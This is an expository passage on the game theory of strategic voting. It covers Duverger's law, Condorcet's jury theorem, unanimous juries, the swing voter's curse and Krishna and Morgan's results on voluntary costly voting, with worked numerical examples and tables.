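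Beliefs about who can win can even keep a candidate competitive when every voter prefers the same rival. Myerson (1999), in *Theoretical comparisons of electoral systems*, imagines an old, corrupt party and a new, honest one on both the left and the right. Every voter prefers the honest party on each side to the corrupt one. But if the contest has always been between the two corrupt parties, a left-wing voter who switches to the honest left-wing party risks letting the right win and has almost no chance of electing the party she prefers. All the voters may therefore stick with the corrupt parties, although there is another equilibrium in which nobody votes for them. Bouton and Ogden (2017), in *Group-based Voting in Multicandidate Elections*, count this among the weaknesses of pivotal-voter models, which allow almost any candidate to be a serious contender.

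Theorists have tried to reduce the number of equilibria. Messner and Polborn's *Robust Political Equilibria under Plurality and Runoff Rule* (2002) assumes that voters occasionally mark the wrong name and that like-minded voters can coordinate. At most two candidates then receive votes, so C's sincere 40 per cent victory is no longer an equilibrium. But a majority that splits its vote seems to lack the ability to coordinate.

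Under approval voting, where people may vote for as many candidates as they like, a voter in a three-candidate race should always include her favourite and leave out her last choice. She need only decide about the one in between. In the example above, no approval-voting equilibrium makes C the sole likely winner. Under the Borda rule, which in a three-candidate race gives two points to a voter's top-ranked candidate and one to the next, voters can gain by ranking the candidates insincerely. In Weber's example, a voter values the candidates at 10, 5 and 0 and expects a close race between her first two choices. She does best to rank the candidate she likes least second.

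### When the trailing candidates are too close to tell apart

Palfrey recognised exceptions to the two-candidate result, including a race with one strong candidate and two equally weak ones. Palfrey thought India, with its dominant Congress party and divided opposition, was an example, but considered this exception unlikely because it seemed to require the two weaker candidates to have exactly the same number of sincere supporters. Cox showed, in a 1994 article and in the book *Making Votes Count* (1997), that voters' own choices can create a near-tie between the two weaker candidates. Myatt explains in *On the Theory of Strategic Voting* (2004) that this happens when a precise fraction of the second candidate's supporters switch to the third.

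Suppose that C has 40 per cent support, B has 33 and A has 27, and that A's and B's supporters all rank C last. If one in eleven of B's supporters votes for A, A and B each get 30 per cent. Let λ be spread evenly between 0 and 1 among B's supporters, so that those who switch have λ above 10/11. They gain by switching if A is 1.1 times as likely as B to be level with C. In a large electorate, an expected lead for A over B of only about 0.6 of a vote is enough for this. In this equilibrium, the insincere voters desert the more popular of the two trailing candidates.

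This balance would be easy to upset. If A's expected lead over B grew to 20 votes, A would be about 23 times as likely to catch C, and nearly all of B's supporters would abandon B. Myerson similarly calls such equilibria unstable because a trailing candidate who seems to have slipped loses more and more support. He admits that this account of voters adjusting to successive polls is not a rigorous equilibrium analysis.

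Cox also studied districts that elect several members, where each voter has one vote and the candidates with the most votes take the seats. Votes for hopeless candidates and votes for certain winners are both wasted there. If there are M seats, the important race is between the candidates in places M and M + 1, and voters tend to concentrate on M + 1 contenders. Duverger's law is the case of one seat. According to Myerson, Steven Reed in 1991 and Cox in 1994 found evidence for the general pattern in Japanese legislative elections.

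In the 1970 Senate race in New York, the weaker of the two liberal candidates finished well behind the other but kept many supporters. Neither Palfrey's two-candidate outcome nor Cox's near-tie matches this result. Myatt argues that it can happen because voters don't all know who is trailing. A voter who has only her own impression of the race has to worry that others are switching in the opposite direction, so only some supporters desert the weaker candidate. Bouton and Ogden point out that the two-candidate equilibria still exist in a later version of Myatt's model, so uncertainty allows a divided vote but doesn't guarantee one.

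### The assumption of full turnout

All these models assume that everyone votes. Xefteris (2019), in *Strategic voting when participation is costly*, notes that earlier theorists had confirmed Duverger's argument only when voting is free or compulsory. Palfrey thought the theorem would survive abstention as long as some fixed fraction of citizens had no net cost of voting, but he had not worked out the case in which everyone has a net cost. The cost of voting does not enter the desertion condition, but it matters if a voter can stay home. In the worked example with λ = 0.5, a vote for B is worth 0.0045 and a vote for A is worth 0.0015, so she would do better to abstain at any cost above 0.0045. Models from 2017 to 2019 allow her to do so.

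## 1996 to 1999: why sincerity can fail with only two alternatives

When a voter knows which of two alternatives she prefers, voting for the other never helps her. Palfrey and Rosenthal wrote in 1985 that uncertainty about what the winner would do in office changes nothing, because each voter supports the candidate with the better expected results. This is right if nobody else knows anything that would change her mind, but if others do, she may be better off voting against the alternative that looks better to her.

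### Condorcet's jury theorem

The study of voting with common values goes back to an essay on majority decisions that the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group has to choose between two alternatives, one of which is right for everybody. Each member has the same probability of judging correctly, above one half, and the members' errors are independent. Condorcet showed that a majority is then more likely to be right than any one member, and that its chance of being right rises towards certainty as the group grows. If each member is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right 65 per cent of the time in a group of three, 73 per cent in a group of nine, and about 98 per cent in a group of 101.

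The calculation assumes that people vote for whichever alternative their own evidence favours. Such voting need not be an equilibrium, even though the voters all want the same thing and have no reason to mislead one another. Austen-Smith and Banks therefore concluded in 1996 that rational choice did not yet provide a satisfactory basis for the claim that majorities always do better than individuals.

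### Nine voters who must vote

In one example, all nine members of a group must vote, and A and B are equally likely to be the right choice. If A is right, each member receives an A signal with probability 0.9 and a B signal with probability 0.1. If B is right, each receives a B signal with probability 0.6 and an A signal with probability 0.4. Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim (2014) used these numbers in a laboratory experiment in *Compulsory versus Voluntary Voting*. They think signals of unequal accuracy are common. In a criminal trial, for example, guilt may leave clear physical evidence, while the evidence of innocence is often circumstantial, such as an alibi.

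A signals are fairly common even when B is right, so an A signal is weak evidence. It favours A by 0.9 to 0.4, or 2.25 to 1, so the probability that A is right is 69 per cent. B signals are rare when A is right, so a B signal favours B by 0.6 to 0.1, or 6 to 1. A member deciding alone would follow either signal, so a sincere vote here is a vote for one's signal.

Now suppose that eight members vote sincerely and the ninth, who has an A signal, is deciding what to do. Her vote matters only if the others split four to four. There are 70 ways to choose which four vote for A, so the probability of a split is

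- 70 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1⁴, or about 0.0046, if A is right;
- 70 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4⁴, or about 0.232, if B is right.

The split is about 51 times as likely if B is right, because four B signals out of eight would be very unlikely if A were right. Her own signal favours A by only 2.25 to 1. Together, the split and her signal favour B by about 22 to 1, so she should vote for B.

She votes without knowing whether the others are tied, and she should still believe that A is probably right. But her vote affects the result only if they are tied. A vote for B makes a correct decision wrong with probability 0.69 × 0.0046, or 0.003, and prevents a mistake with probability 0.31 × 0.232, or 0.071. Voting against her signal therefore raises the group's chance of being right by nearly seven percentage points.

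### The equilibrium

That calculation assumed eight sincere colleagues, but colleagues with A signals can reach the same conclusion. If all nine voted for B whatever they saw, B would win every time, and the group would be right half the time. This is an equilibrium, since no single vote could change the result, but it uses nobody's information.

Suppose instead that half of the members with A signals vote for B. Some of the B votes in a four-four split then come from members who saw A signals, so the split favours A by nearly 6 to 1. A member with an A signal should now vote for A. At some share between zero (full sincerity) and one half, the evidence from a split exactly cancels an A signal.

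Let *v* be the probability that a member with an A signal votes for A, and let members with B signals always vote for B. Each member then votes for A with probability 0.9*v* if A is right and 0.4*v* if B is right. A member with an A signal is indifferent between her two votes when

2.25 × [0.9*v*(1 − 0.9*v*)]⁴ = [0.4*v*(1 − 0.4*v*)]⁴.

The factor of 70 would appear on both sides, so it drops out. Taking fourth roots and dividing by *v* leaves

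1.2247 × 0.9(1 − 0.9*v*) = 0.4(1 − 0.4*v*),

which gives *v* ≈ 0.844. Members with A signals therefore vote against them 15.6 per cent of the time. The odds can be checked directly.

| | If A is right | If B is right |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that another member votes for A | 0.760 | 0.338 |
| Chance that another member votes for B | 0.240 | 0.662 |
| Chance that eight others split four to four | 0.0778 | 0.1751 |

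The split is now 2.25 times as likely if B is right, which balances an A signal. For a member with a B signal, the odds in favour of B are 2.25 × 6, or 13.5 to 1, so she votes sincerely. Bhattacharya and colleagues show that this is the only equilibrium in which votes depend on signals and members with the same signal behave alike.

The equilibrium works if about one in six members with A signals votes for B and the others can't predict which ones will, so nobody has to toss a weighted coin. It is less convincing in another respect, because members with A signals are exactly indifferent between the two votes and so have no reason to vote for B at this rate rather than another.

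### When a sincere vote is safe

If both signals were correct with the same probability, a four-four split would be equally likely whichever alternative was right. The split would therefore provide no evidence, and each member would do best to follow her own signal. Sincere voting under majority rule is thus an equilibrium when the signals are equally accurate, the states are equally likely and the number of voters is odd.

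Sincere voting can still be an equilibrium in a small group when the two signals differ in precision. Suppose A signals are correct 70 per cent of the time and B signals 60 per cent. An A signal then favours A by 1.75 to 1, while each pair of opposing signals favours B by 0.24 to 0.21, or about 1.14 to 1. In a group of nine, if the other eight members split evenly, their four pairs of signals favour B by 1.71 to 1, which is not quite enough to outweigh a member's own A signal. In a group of eleven, five pairs favour B by 1.95 to 1, and sincere voting is no longer an equilibrium. The same happens with any difference in precision, however small, once the group is large enough. With the original precisions of 0.9 and 0.6, it happens in a group of only three.

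Changing the voting rule can also make sincere voting a best response. If the nine members could pool their signals, they should choose A only if at least seven were A signals. Seven A signals favour A by 2.25⁷, or 292 to 1, which outweighs the 36 to 1 in favour of B from the other two signals. Six A signals favour A by only 130 to 1, which is less than the 216 to 1 in favour of B from the other three. Suppose A needs seven votes to win. A member is then pivotal when exactly six of the other eight vote for A. If those eight vote sincerely, there are seven A signals in all when she has an A signal, so she should vote for A, and only six when she has a B signal, so she should vote for B. In both cases her best response is to vote sincerely.

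Austen-Smith and Banks found that, in general, when members are equally well informed and share the same aim, sincere voting is an equilibrium under the rule that makes the best use of their signals. According to *Committee Decisions*, the result still holds if members differ slightly in their preferences and prior beliefs. In a large committee, the best rule depends only on how precise the signals are. With precisions of 0.9 and 0.6, A should need about 69 per cent of the vote.

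### Unanimous juries

Few institutions choose their voting rules this way, and a rule that requires too much agreement can do great damage. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued this in 1998 against requiring a unanimous jury vote to convict.

Suppose that twelve jurors each receive a signal of guilt or innocence that is correct with probability 0.8, that guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and that jurors consider both kinds of error equally bad. Under unanimity, a juror's vote matters only if the other eleven vote to convict. If those eleven are voting sincerely, they all received signals of guilt. The odds of guilt are then 4¹⁰ to one, or more than a million to one, even if her own signal is of innocence, so she should vote to convict.

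In the equilibrium of this example, jurors with signals of innocence vote to convict 81 per cent of the time. The jury convicts 14 per cent of innocent defendants and acquits 37 per cent of guilty ones. Adding jurors does not help, because each then becomes even more willing to vote against a signal of innocence. As the jury grows, it convicts close to 16 per cent of innocent defendants and still acquits 37 per cent of guilty ones. Eleven jurors deciding by simple majority would vote sincerely and reach the wrong verdict about 1 per cent of the time. Unanimity would also be a poor rule for sincere jurors, because twelve of them would hardly ever convict an innocent defendant but would acquit 93 per cent of guilty ones.

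This model leaves out two features of real juries, hung juries and deliberation. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) identifies general conditions under which adding either one makes sincere voting an equilibrium, and finds that unanimity then outperforms every other rule. Suppose that acquittal must also be unanimous, that any disagreement leads to a mistrial, and that jurors rate a mistrial halfway between a right and a wrong verdict. A juror is now pivotal both when the other eleven all vote to convict and when they all vote to acquit. If they are sincere and she has a signal of innocence, she should think it four times as likely that all eleven will vote to acquit as that all will vote to convict, so she votes to acquit. With deliberation, jurors who want the same verdict can reveal their signals in a straw poll and then all vote for whatever the combined evidence supports.

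The maximum strength of a single piece of evidence also matters. In the example above, no signal favours innocence by more than 4 to 1. In *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2026) study jurors whose signals vary continuously, with higher signals pointing more strongly to guilt. Each juror votes to convict if her signal is above some cutoff. If conviction requires *k* votes, the jury convicts exactly when the *k*-th highest signal is above that cutoff. In equilibrium, a pivotal juror whose signal is at the cutoff would be indifferent between convicting and acquitting. The jury therefore reaches the verdict that the juror with the *k*-th highest signal would choose if she knew her rank.

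Under unanimity, the lowest signal is decisive. Di Tillio and colleagues show that a very large unanimous jury is almost certain to be right only if signals of innocence can be arbitrarily strong, a condition they trace to 2001 work by John Duggan and César Martinelli. The condition holds if a signal is the truth plus normally distributed noise, but not if the noise is logistic, which has heavier tails. The condition is unnecessary if the numbers of votes needed to convict and to acquit both grow without limit as the jury grows. The jury then reaches the right verdict in the limit as long as signals are distributed differently for guilty and innocent defendants and higher signals are stronger evidence of guilt.

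The same method can be applied to Condorcet's other question, whether adding a juror makes the decision more accurate. With normal or logistic noise it does, whether the number of votes needed to convict stays the same or rises by one. Exponential noise can only push a signal up, so low signals are more reliable than high ones. If the jury then grows while the number of votes needed to convict stays fixed, the decisive signal becomes higher and less reliable, and the decision becomes less accurate.

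Di Tillio and colleagues also report, from a companion paper, that the bad results in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's unanimity model depend on unstable equilibria. Because of this, and because the model omits deliberation, the 1998 argument gives only weak grounds for abolishing unanimous verdicts. It is still a good demonstration that voters respond to the rule, so one cannot judge a rule by assuming they will vote sincerely under it.

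### Why insincere voters can still choose well

Andrew McLennan showed in 1998 that Condorcet's conclusion largely holds even when his assumption of sincere voting fails. If the combination of strategies that gives the group its best chance of being right were not an equilibrium, some member could improve her expected payoff by changing her strategy. Since everyone has the same payoff, her change would also improve the group's chance, which is impossible because it was already the best. The best combination is therefore always an equilibrium. It is also at least as good as sincere voting, so wherever sincere voting would lead a large group to the right answer, some equilibrium does too.

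For the nine voters, the gains are considerable.

| How the nine vote | Correct if A is right | Correct if B is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sincerely, majority rule | 99.9% | 73.3% | 86.6% |
| 15.6% of those with A signals vote for B, majority rule | 95.8% | 84.8% | 90.3% |
| Two always vote for B and seven are sincere, majority rule | 97.4% | 90.4% | 93.9% |
| All sincerely, A needs seven votes | 94.7% | 97.5% | 96.1% |

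Sincere voters choose A too often because A signals are common in both states. A few insincere votes for B correct for this. Having two people always vote for B is also an equilibrium, and it does better because no one votes randomly, but nine people in identical positions would have to agree on which two. If they cannot, the 15.6 per cent equilibrium is the best they can do while all following the same strategy. The last row matches the result they would get by pooling all their signals.

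In a large electorate with the same signals, the share of voters with A signals who vote insincerely rises to about 23 per cent. A's expected vote share is then 69 per cent if A is the right alternative and 31 per cent if it is wrong. These shares are equally far from one half, so a tie is about equally likely in either state and is no longer strong evidence for B. They are also far enough from one half that the right alternative almost always wins.

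Strategic voting can even correct an election that sincere voters would get wrong. In the pandemic vote from Han and colleagues, high signals arrive with probability 0.8 if the risk is high and 0.6 if it is low. If the two states are instead made equally likely, sincere voters would impose restrictions in either case. But if about 29 per cent of those with high signals vote against restrictions, the expected vote in favour is 57 per cent when the risk is high and 43 per cent when it is low, so a large electorate gets the decision right. As the electorate grows, the equilibrium in which voters with the same signal behave alike approaches this voting pattern.

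These examples assume that all voters have the same aim, and McLennan's argument depends on that assumption. In a 1997 article, Feddersen and Pesendorfer allowed voters' preferences to differ, so that some need much stronger evidence than others before they change sides. There too, a large election almost always produces the result that a majority would want if everyone knew the facts. Han and colleagues extend this to voters who can coordinate in groups. As the electorate grows, a way of voting leads to the informed majority's choice if no group could make its members appreciably better off by voting differently. Sincere voting leads to that choice only when it meets this condition.

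The requirement about groups excludes the equilibrium in which all nine voters choose B regardless of their signals. McLennan showed that a good equilibrium exists, but his result does not rule out this one, so voters might still end up in a bad equilibrium.

### The swing voter's curse

Everyone in the nine-voter example has some information and must vote. If people differ in how much they know and can abstain, those who know least may do best to leave the decision to others, even when voting costs them nothing. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer 1995), published in 1996, illustrates this with a choice between the status quo and an alternative that may be expensive. Everyone prefers the status quo if the alternative's cost is high, and the alternative if its cost is low. At least one voter knows the cost, though nobody knows how many do. The rest know only that it is high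 with probability 0.9.

Suppose the uninformed all vote sincerely, for the status quo. The other votes can then be nearly tied only if informed voters who know that the cost is low have voted for the alternative. An uninformed voter is therefore pivotal only when the alternative is right, so she should vote for it. But if all the uninformed voted for the alternative, each would be pivotal only when the status quo was right. Abstaining avoids this problem. If all the other uninformed voters abstain, an uninformed voter's vote can matter only by cancelling the correct vote of a lone informed voter. With one informed and one uninformed voter, the decision is always right if the uninformed voter abstains. If she votes for the status quo, which she is 90 per cent sure is right, the chance of a correct decision falls to 95 per cent.

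Feddersen and Pesendorfer named this the swing voter's curse after the winner's curse in auctions. If bidders for an oil lease each offer what their own survey suggests it is worth, the winner has probably overpaid, because everyone else's survey was less favourable. A sensible bidder allows for what winning would imply about the other surveys, just as a sensible voter allows for what being pivotal would imply about the other votes.

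*The Swing Voter's Curse* proves more generally that an uninformed voter who is indifferent between voting for either candidate strictly prefers to abstain. Because informed voters support the right candidate, the wrong one is more likely to be a vote behind, so an uninformed vote is more likely to help the wrong candidate. Bahar Leventoglu found an error in the published proof, but Fey and Kim (2000) supplied a correct proof in a comment on the paper, so the result stands. *Aggregating information by voting* extends the idea to electorates in which everyone has some information but its quality varies. Many voters with weaker signals ignore them and abstain.

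Some uninformed voters vote when the electorate includes partisans, who support the same side whatever the facts. In one of Feddersen and Pesendorfer's examples, 36 per cent of voters always support one candidate, 28 per cent always support the other, and 36 per cent are independents, a tenth of whom know which candidate is better. The uninformed independents make up about 32 per cent of the electorate. A quarter of them, or 8 per cent of the electorate, vote for the candidate with fewer partisans, which cancels the other's lead, and the rest abstain. The informed independents then decide the election, though they are fewer than 4 per cent of the electorate, and the better candidate wins by about five percentage points of the votes cast.

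In this example, uninformed voters support the candidate with fewer partisans even if they believe that candidate is probably the worse one. In a large electorate, their initial beliefs barely affect how they behave. If they all voted instead for the candidate with more partisans, and that candidate had a 90 per cent chance of being the better one, that candidate would always win and the electorate would choose wrongly one time in ten.

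The theory helps explain why people who are already in the polling booth leave part of the ballot blank. In Illinois in 1994, 3,106,566 people voted for governor but only 2,144,200 voted on an amendment to the state constitution. The cost of getting to the polls cannot explain the difference, and neither can fatigue, because the amendment came first on the ballot. But the figures would be the same if nearly a million voters didn't care about the amendment, so they do not show that anyone abstained to defer to better-informed voters. The theory is also consistent with the fact that better-educated people vote more.

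The theory doesn't explain why those voters came to the polls. Feddersen and Pesendorfer acknowledge that adding a positive cost of voting to their model would eliminate turnout in a large electorate, for the reason Palfrey and Rosenthal gave in 1985. They suggest that people may get some satisfaction from going to the polls and then decide which contests to vote in. Krishna and Morgan later studied a common-values model with costly voting and found that the option to stay home restores sincere voting among those who turn out.

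## 2008 to 2012: how the option to stay home restores sincere voting

When everyone has to choose A or B, voters with the weaker signal can stop their side from winning too often only by sometimes voting against that signal. If they may abstain, voting less often can have a similar effect. In *On the Benefits of Costly Voting* (2008), Krishna and Morgan showed that sincere voting is an equilibrium when voting is voluntary and costly, even though the voters share one aim and have different information. They published the finished result in *Voluntary Voting* (2012), which makes the stronger claim that every equilibrium is sincere.

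### Three voters

Krishna and Morgan introduce the idea with a three-voter example. A and B are equally likely to be right. If A is right, all three voters receive A signals. If B is right, each voter receives a B signal with a fixed probability, say 0.6, and an A signal otherwise. A single B signal therefore proves that B is right, while an A signal is only weak evidence for A.

Suppose first that all three must vote. If the other two vote sincerely, a voter with an A signal can change the result only when those two split, which means one of them has a B signal. B is then certainly right, so she should vote for B. In equilibrium, about 10 per cent of voters with A signals do so.

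Now suppose that voting is free and anyone may abstain. Voters with B signals know the answer and always vote. If voters with A signals sometimes stay home, a vote for A can also matter when A is right and neither of the others has turned out. Let *p* be the probability that a voter with an A signal votes. She is indifferent between voting for A and staying home when

(1 − *p*)² = 0.4 × [0.16(1 − *p*)² + 0.48].

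The left side is the chance that her vote matters if A is right, which requires both of the others to stay home. The bracket is the chance that it matters if B is right. This happens if both of the others have A signals and stay home, or if exactly one of them has a B signal. The factor of 0.4 appears because an A signal is 0.4 times as likely when B is right as when A is right. The solution is *p* ≈ 0.55. At that rate, a voter with an A signal would do worse by voting for B than by staying home, so everyone who votes is sincere.

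| How the three behave | Correct if A is right | Correct if B is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vote sincerely | 100% | 64.8% | 82.4% |
| All must vote, and 10% of those with A signals vote for B | 97.1% | 70.6% | 83.8% |
| 45% of those with A signals stay home, and the rest vote sincerely | 95.4% | 78.1% | 86.7% |

Abstention corrects the bias towards A better than insincere voting does. Switching sides moves the margin by two votes, while staying home moves it by one, so abstention can produce the same average correction with less randomness.

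### The theorem

In the general model, the size of the electorate follows a Poisson distribution with mean *n*. Each voter receives an A signal with probability *r* if A is right, and a B signal with probability *s* if B is right. Both probabilities are between one half and 1, and *r* is larger than *s*, so a B signal is stronger evidence than an A signal, as in the nine-voter example of the previous section. Each voter also has a private cost of voting, which ranges from zero to the full value of a right decision and does not depend on her signal. Knowing her signal and cost, she votes for A, votes for B or stays home.

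The theorem is that in every equilibrium, some voters with each signal turn out, and everyone who turns out votes for the alternative her signal favours. It holds for any expected size of the electorate.

### Who turns out

The proof starts by assuming that everyone who votes is sincere and works out who will vote. A vote for A does good if A is right and harm if B is right. A voter with an A signal thinks that A is right with probability *q* = *r*/(*r* + 1 − *s*), so before costs, a vote for A is worth

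*q* × (chance that it changes the winner if A is right) − (1 − *q*) × (chance that it changes the winner if B is right).

This value is the cutoff cost for voters with A signals, and a matching formula gives the cutoff for those with B signals. The cutoffs determine turnout, turnout determines the pivot probabilities, and the pivot probabilities determine the cutoffs. By a standard fixed-point theorem, at least one pair of cutoffs is consistent with the pivot probabilities it produces.

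Neither cutoff can be zero. If nobody with an A signal voted, a vote for A could matter only if B had at most one vote. That would suggest that few people had B signals, and therefore that A was right. A voter with an A signal and a low enough cost would then want to vote.

Voters with A signals must also turn out at a lower rate than those with B signals. If the two rates were equal, close results would be more common when B was right, because signals are more evenly mixed in that state. Voters with B signals would then gain more from voting, so they would turn out at a higher rate. The same would happen if voters with A signals had the higher rate, so neither case can be an equilibrium.

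In Krishna and Morgan's numerical example, *n* is 100, *r* is 3/4 and *s* is 2/3. The chance that a voter's cost is below *c* is *c*<sup>1/3</sup>, so low costs are common. In equilibrium, 15 per cent of voters with A signals and 18 per cent of those with B signals vote.

| | If A is right | If B is right |
|---|---|---|
| Expected votes for A | 11.4 | 5.1 |
| Expected votes for B | 4.5 | 12.1 |
| Chance that one more vote for A changes the winner | 1.78% | 2.86% |
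| Chance that one more vote for B changes the winner | 2.80% | 1.87% |

A voter with an A signal thinks A is right with probability 0.692. A vote for A is worth 0.692 × 1.78 − 0.308 × 2.86, or about 0.35 per cent of the stake, and 15 per cent of voters have costs below that. For a voter with a B signal, a vote for B is worth about 0.59 per cent of the stake. With only 16 or 17 people expected to vote, the right alternative wins about 96 per cent of the time.

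### Why those who vote are sincere

The central step is a lemma about close results. A vote for A matters when A is level or one vote behind, and a vote for B matters when A is level or one vote ahead. Krishna and Morgan prove that if each alternative's expected number of votes is higher when it is right than when it is wrong, the cases in which a vote for B matters are always better evidence for A than the cases in which a vote for A matters. In the example, the cases in which a vote for B matters favour A by 1.5 to 1, and those in which a vote for A matters favour B by 1.6 to 1.

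A voter with an A signal who is willing to bear the cost of voting for A must believe that A is probably right in the cases where a vote for A matters. Otherwise the vote would not be worth its cost. By the lemma, she must be even more confident in A in the cases where a vote for B matters. Voting for B would therefore be worse than staying home, even if it cost nothing. In the example, it would lose her about 1.4 per cent of the stake. The same argument applies to voters with B signals.

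The argument fails under compulsory voting because people may have to vote even when neither ballot is worth casting. Voting against their signal may then do less harm than voting with it.

The remaining step is to rule out equilibria in which some people vote insincerely. The two groups cannot both do so, because a vote for A is always worth more to someone with an A signal than to someone with a B signal. Krishna and Morgan also show that the votes cannot all go to one alternative. The last possibility is that one group votes sincerely and the other divides its votes. If voters with A signals divided their votes, they would have to find the two ballots equally good and at least as good as staying home. Voters with B signals would turn out at a higher rate, so the lemma would still apply. But by the lemma, if a vote for A is at least as good as staying home, a vote for B must be worse.

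Sincere voting requires only that a voter's signal outweigh the evidence from a close result, which need not be neutral. Krishna and Morgan point out that turnout does not adjust until a pivotal voter considers the two states equally likely before she considers her own signal. In their example, if the other votes are level or one apart, the probability that A is right is about 49 per cent. But in the cases where a vote for A matters, that probability is only 38 per cent before a voter considers her own signal, and an A signal raises it to 58 per cent.

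### When voting is free

Voters are also sincere in this model when voting is free. In all but very small electorates, everyone with a B signal then votes, while some of those with A signals stay home because their votes would do more harm than good. If everyone voted sincerely, an additional vote for A would correct some mistakes when A was right but cause more when B was right, because close results are more common when B is right. Krishna and Morgan show that the group would therefore do better if slightly fewer people with A signals voted, even though the average vote helps the group. With *r* = 3/4 and *s* = 2/3, this is true for any expected electorate of 11 or more.

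The nine voters of the previous section, whose signals have precisions of 0.9 and 0.6, are right more often as a group when they can abstain. Bhattacharya and colleagues calculate that 54 per cent of those with A signals vote in the sincere equilibrium. The group is then right 93.1 per cent of the time, compared with 90.3 per cent in the equilibrium under compulsory voting. Krishna and Morgan use the same signals with a Poisson electorate and find that voluntary voting improves accuracy by about three percentage points in committees of 5 to 15.

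Such gains are general. When voting is free, all voters have the same aim, so by McLennan's argument the best available combination of strategies is an equilibrium. Allowing abstention only adds strategies, so the best combination cannot get worse. In a large enough electorate, it gets strictly better, because the voters who sometimes vote against their signals when voting is compulsory would rather stay home.

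But the freedom to abstain does not guarantee that a group will reach the better equilibrium. Bhattacharya and colleagues show that with exactly nine eligible voters and no cost of voting, the insincere equilibrium from compulsory voting survives when voting is voluntary. Everyone votes in that equilibrium, so each voter faces eight other votes. Eight votes cannot produce a one-vote margin, so her vote matters only if they are tied. In a tie, a vote for A gains exactly what a vote for B would lose, so a voter who is indifferent between the two ballots gains nothing from either and has no reason to prefer abstaining. In a Poisson electorate, the number of other votes may be odd, and she would strictly prefer to stay home.

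When voting is free, the nine voters have four symmetric equilibria: the sincere one, the insincere one, and two in which everybody votes for the same alternative. A cost of voting removes all but the sincere one, since nobody will bear a cost to cast a vote that is worth nothing. For costs spread evenly between 0 and 10 per cent of the stake, Bhattacharya and colleagues searched numerically for other insincere equilibria and found none. Their result for a fixed electorate therefore applies only to these numbers, whereas Krishna and Morgan's theorem is general but assumes a Poisson electorate.

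### Why large elections still choose correctly

In a large electorate each vote is less likely to matter, so a smaller share of people vote. Krishna and Morgan show that turnout falls towards zero as the electorate grows, but that the expected number of voters with each signal grows without limit. This does not ensure a correct result, because people with B signals turn out at a higher rate and might outvote those with A signals even when A is right.

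They do not, because of how quickly close results become rare. If A expects *x* votes and B expects *y*, the chance of a tie shrinks roughly in proportion to e<sup>−(√*x* − √*y*)²</sup>. Suppose that the gap between √*x* and √*y* were larger when A was right than when B was right. In a large election, a close result would then be overwhelming evidence for B, and nobody with an A signal would want to vote. If the gap were larger when B was right, nobody with a B signal would want to vote. Since both groups do vote, the gap must be nearly the same in both states. This fixes the ratio of their turnout rates, *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub>, in the limit:

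√(*p*<sub>A</sub>/*p*<sub>B</sub>) = (√(1 − *r*) + √*s*)/(√*r* + √(1 − *s*)).

With *r* = 3/4 and *s* = 2/3, voters with A signals turn out at about 83 per cent of the rate of other voters. The right alternative then gets about 71 per cent of the vote in either case. Krishna and Morgan also show that large elections have only one equilibrium.

### When compulsory voting is still better

Large electorates also choose correctly under compulsory voting, but everyone then has to bear the cost of voting. Krishna and Morgan therefore conclude that voluntary voting is better in large elections. When voting is costly, compulsory voting can be better in a small group. If the nine voters have costs spread evenly between zero and 10 per cent of the stake, Bhattacharya and colleagues calculate that under voluntary voting 27 per cent of those with A signals and 55 per cent of those with B signals vote.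 The group is then right about 85.4 per cent of the time. Subtracting average voting costs of 0.8 per cent of the stake leaves each member with 84.6 per cent. Compulsory voting raises accuracy to 90.3 per cent but costs each member 5 per cent on average, which leaves 85.3 per cent.

Ghosal and Lockwood identified the reason. When people vote on their information, each vote can improve the decision for everyone, but a voter deciding whether to turn out counts only her own benefit. In their model, the two signals are equally accurate, and people decide whether to turn out before seeing their signals. They show that when people vote on their signals and only some turn out, a small increase in turnout would make everyone better off. In one example with three voters, signals are right 75 per cent of the time, and costs are spread evenly between zero and 9.38 per cent of the stake. Each voter turns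 out with probability 0.73, and her average payoff after costs is 0.756 of the stake. Compulsory voting would raise it to 0.797. If the highest cost is 9 per cent instead, there are three equilibria, with turnout of 76, 95 and 100 per cent.

The result for large elections also requires some people to have costs close to zero. Krishna and Morgan accept that if everyone's cost is above some minimum, turnout will stay limited and large electorates will keep making mistakes. In this case, they recommend reducing the costs instead of making voting compulsory. But if nobody can reduce them, compulsion may be better than doing nothing. Suppose both signals are right 60 per cent of the time and costs are spread evenly between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the stake. In a very large electorate, only about 76 people will vote, and they will choose correctly 96 per cent of the time. Compulsory voting would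 make the electorate right almost every time, at an average cost of 0.55 per cent of the stake.

### Voters who want different things

Ghosal and Lockwood also allow each voter to have a personal taste for one alternative. She puts weight *w* on her taste and the rest on choosing the right alternative, and her signal is correct with probability *q*. If taste and signal conflict, a sincere voter follows her taste when *w* is above (*q* − ½)/*q* and her signal otherwise. For a signal that is right 75 per cent of the time, this threshold is one third. She votes the same way in equilibrium, because the two signals are equally accurate and a tie gives no information about which alternative is right. Turnout is too high when people vote by taste, as Börgers found, and too low when they vote by signal. If people know both their taste and their signal before deciding whether to attend, the conclusion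 about voting by signal holds only in part. Slightly higher turnout would then help among those whose taste and signal agree, as would slightly lower turnout among those whose taste and signal conflict.

In *Overcoming Ideological Bias in Elections*, Krishna and Morgan (2011) study candidates who differ in both ideology and competence. Voters have imperfect information about competence, but they vote on ideology alone. Under compulsory voting, the candidate with the more popular ideology wins, even if the other candidate would be better for society. When voting is voluntary and costly, turnout adjusts so that a large election always produces the best result for society.

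In *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, Krishna and Morgan leave out competence and let people care about the result to different degrees. Everyone who votes is again sincere, and a supporter votes if her cost is below her stake times the chance that her vote changes the winner. If costs are spread evenly from zero, A's expected vote is therefore proportional to its supporters' total stake times the chance that a vote for A changes the winner. Suppose that A's supporters have more at stake in total than B's. If A expected fewer votes than B, a vote for A would also be more likely to change the winner than a vote for B. Both factors would then be larger for A, so A would expect more votes, which is a contradiction. A minority of 10 per cent can thus beat a majority of 90 per cent if its members care more than nine times as much.

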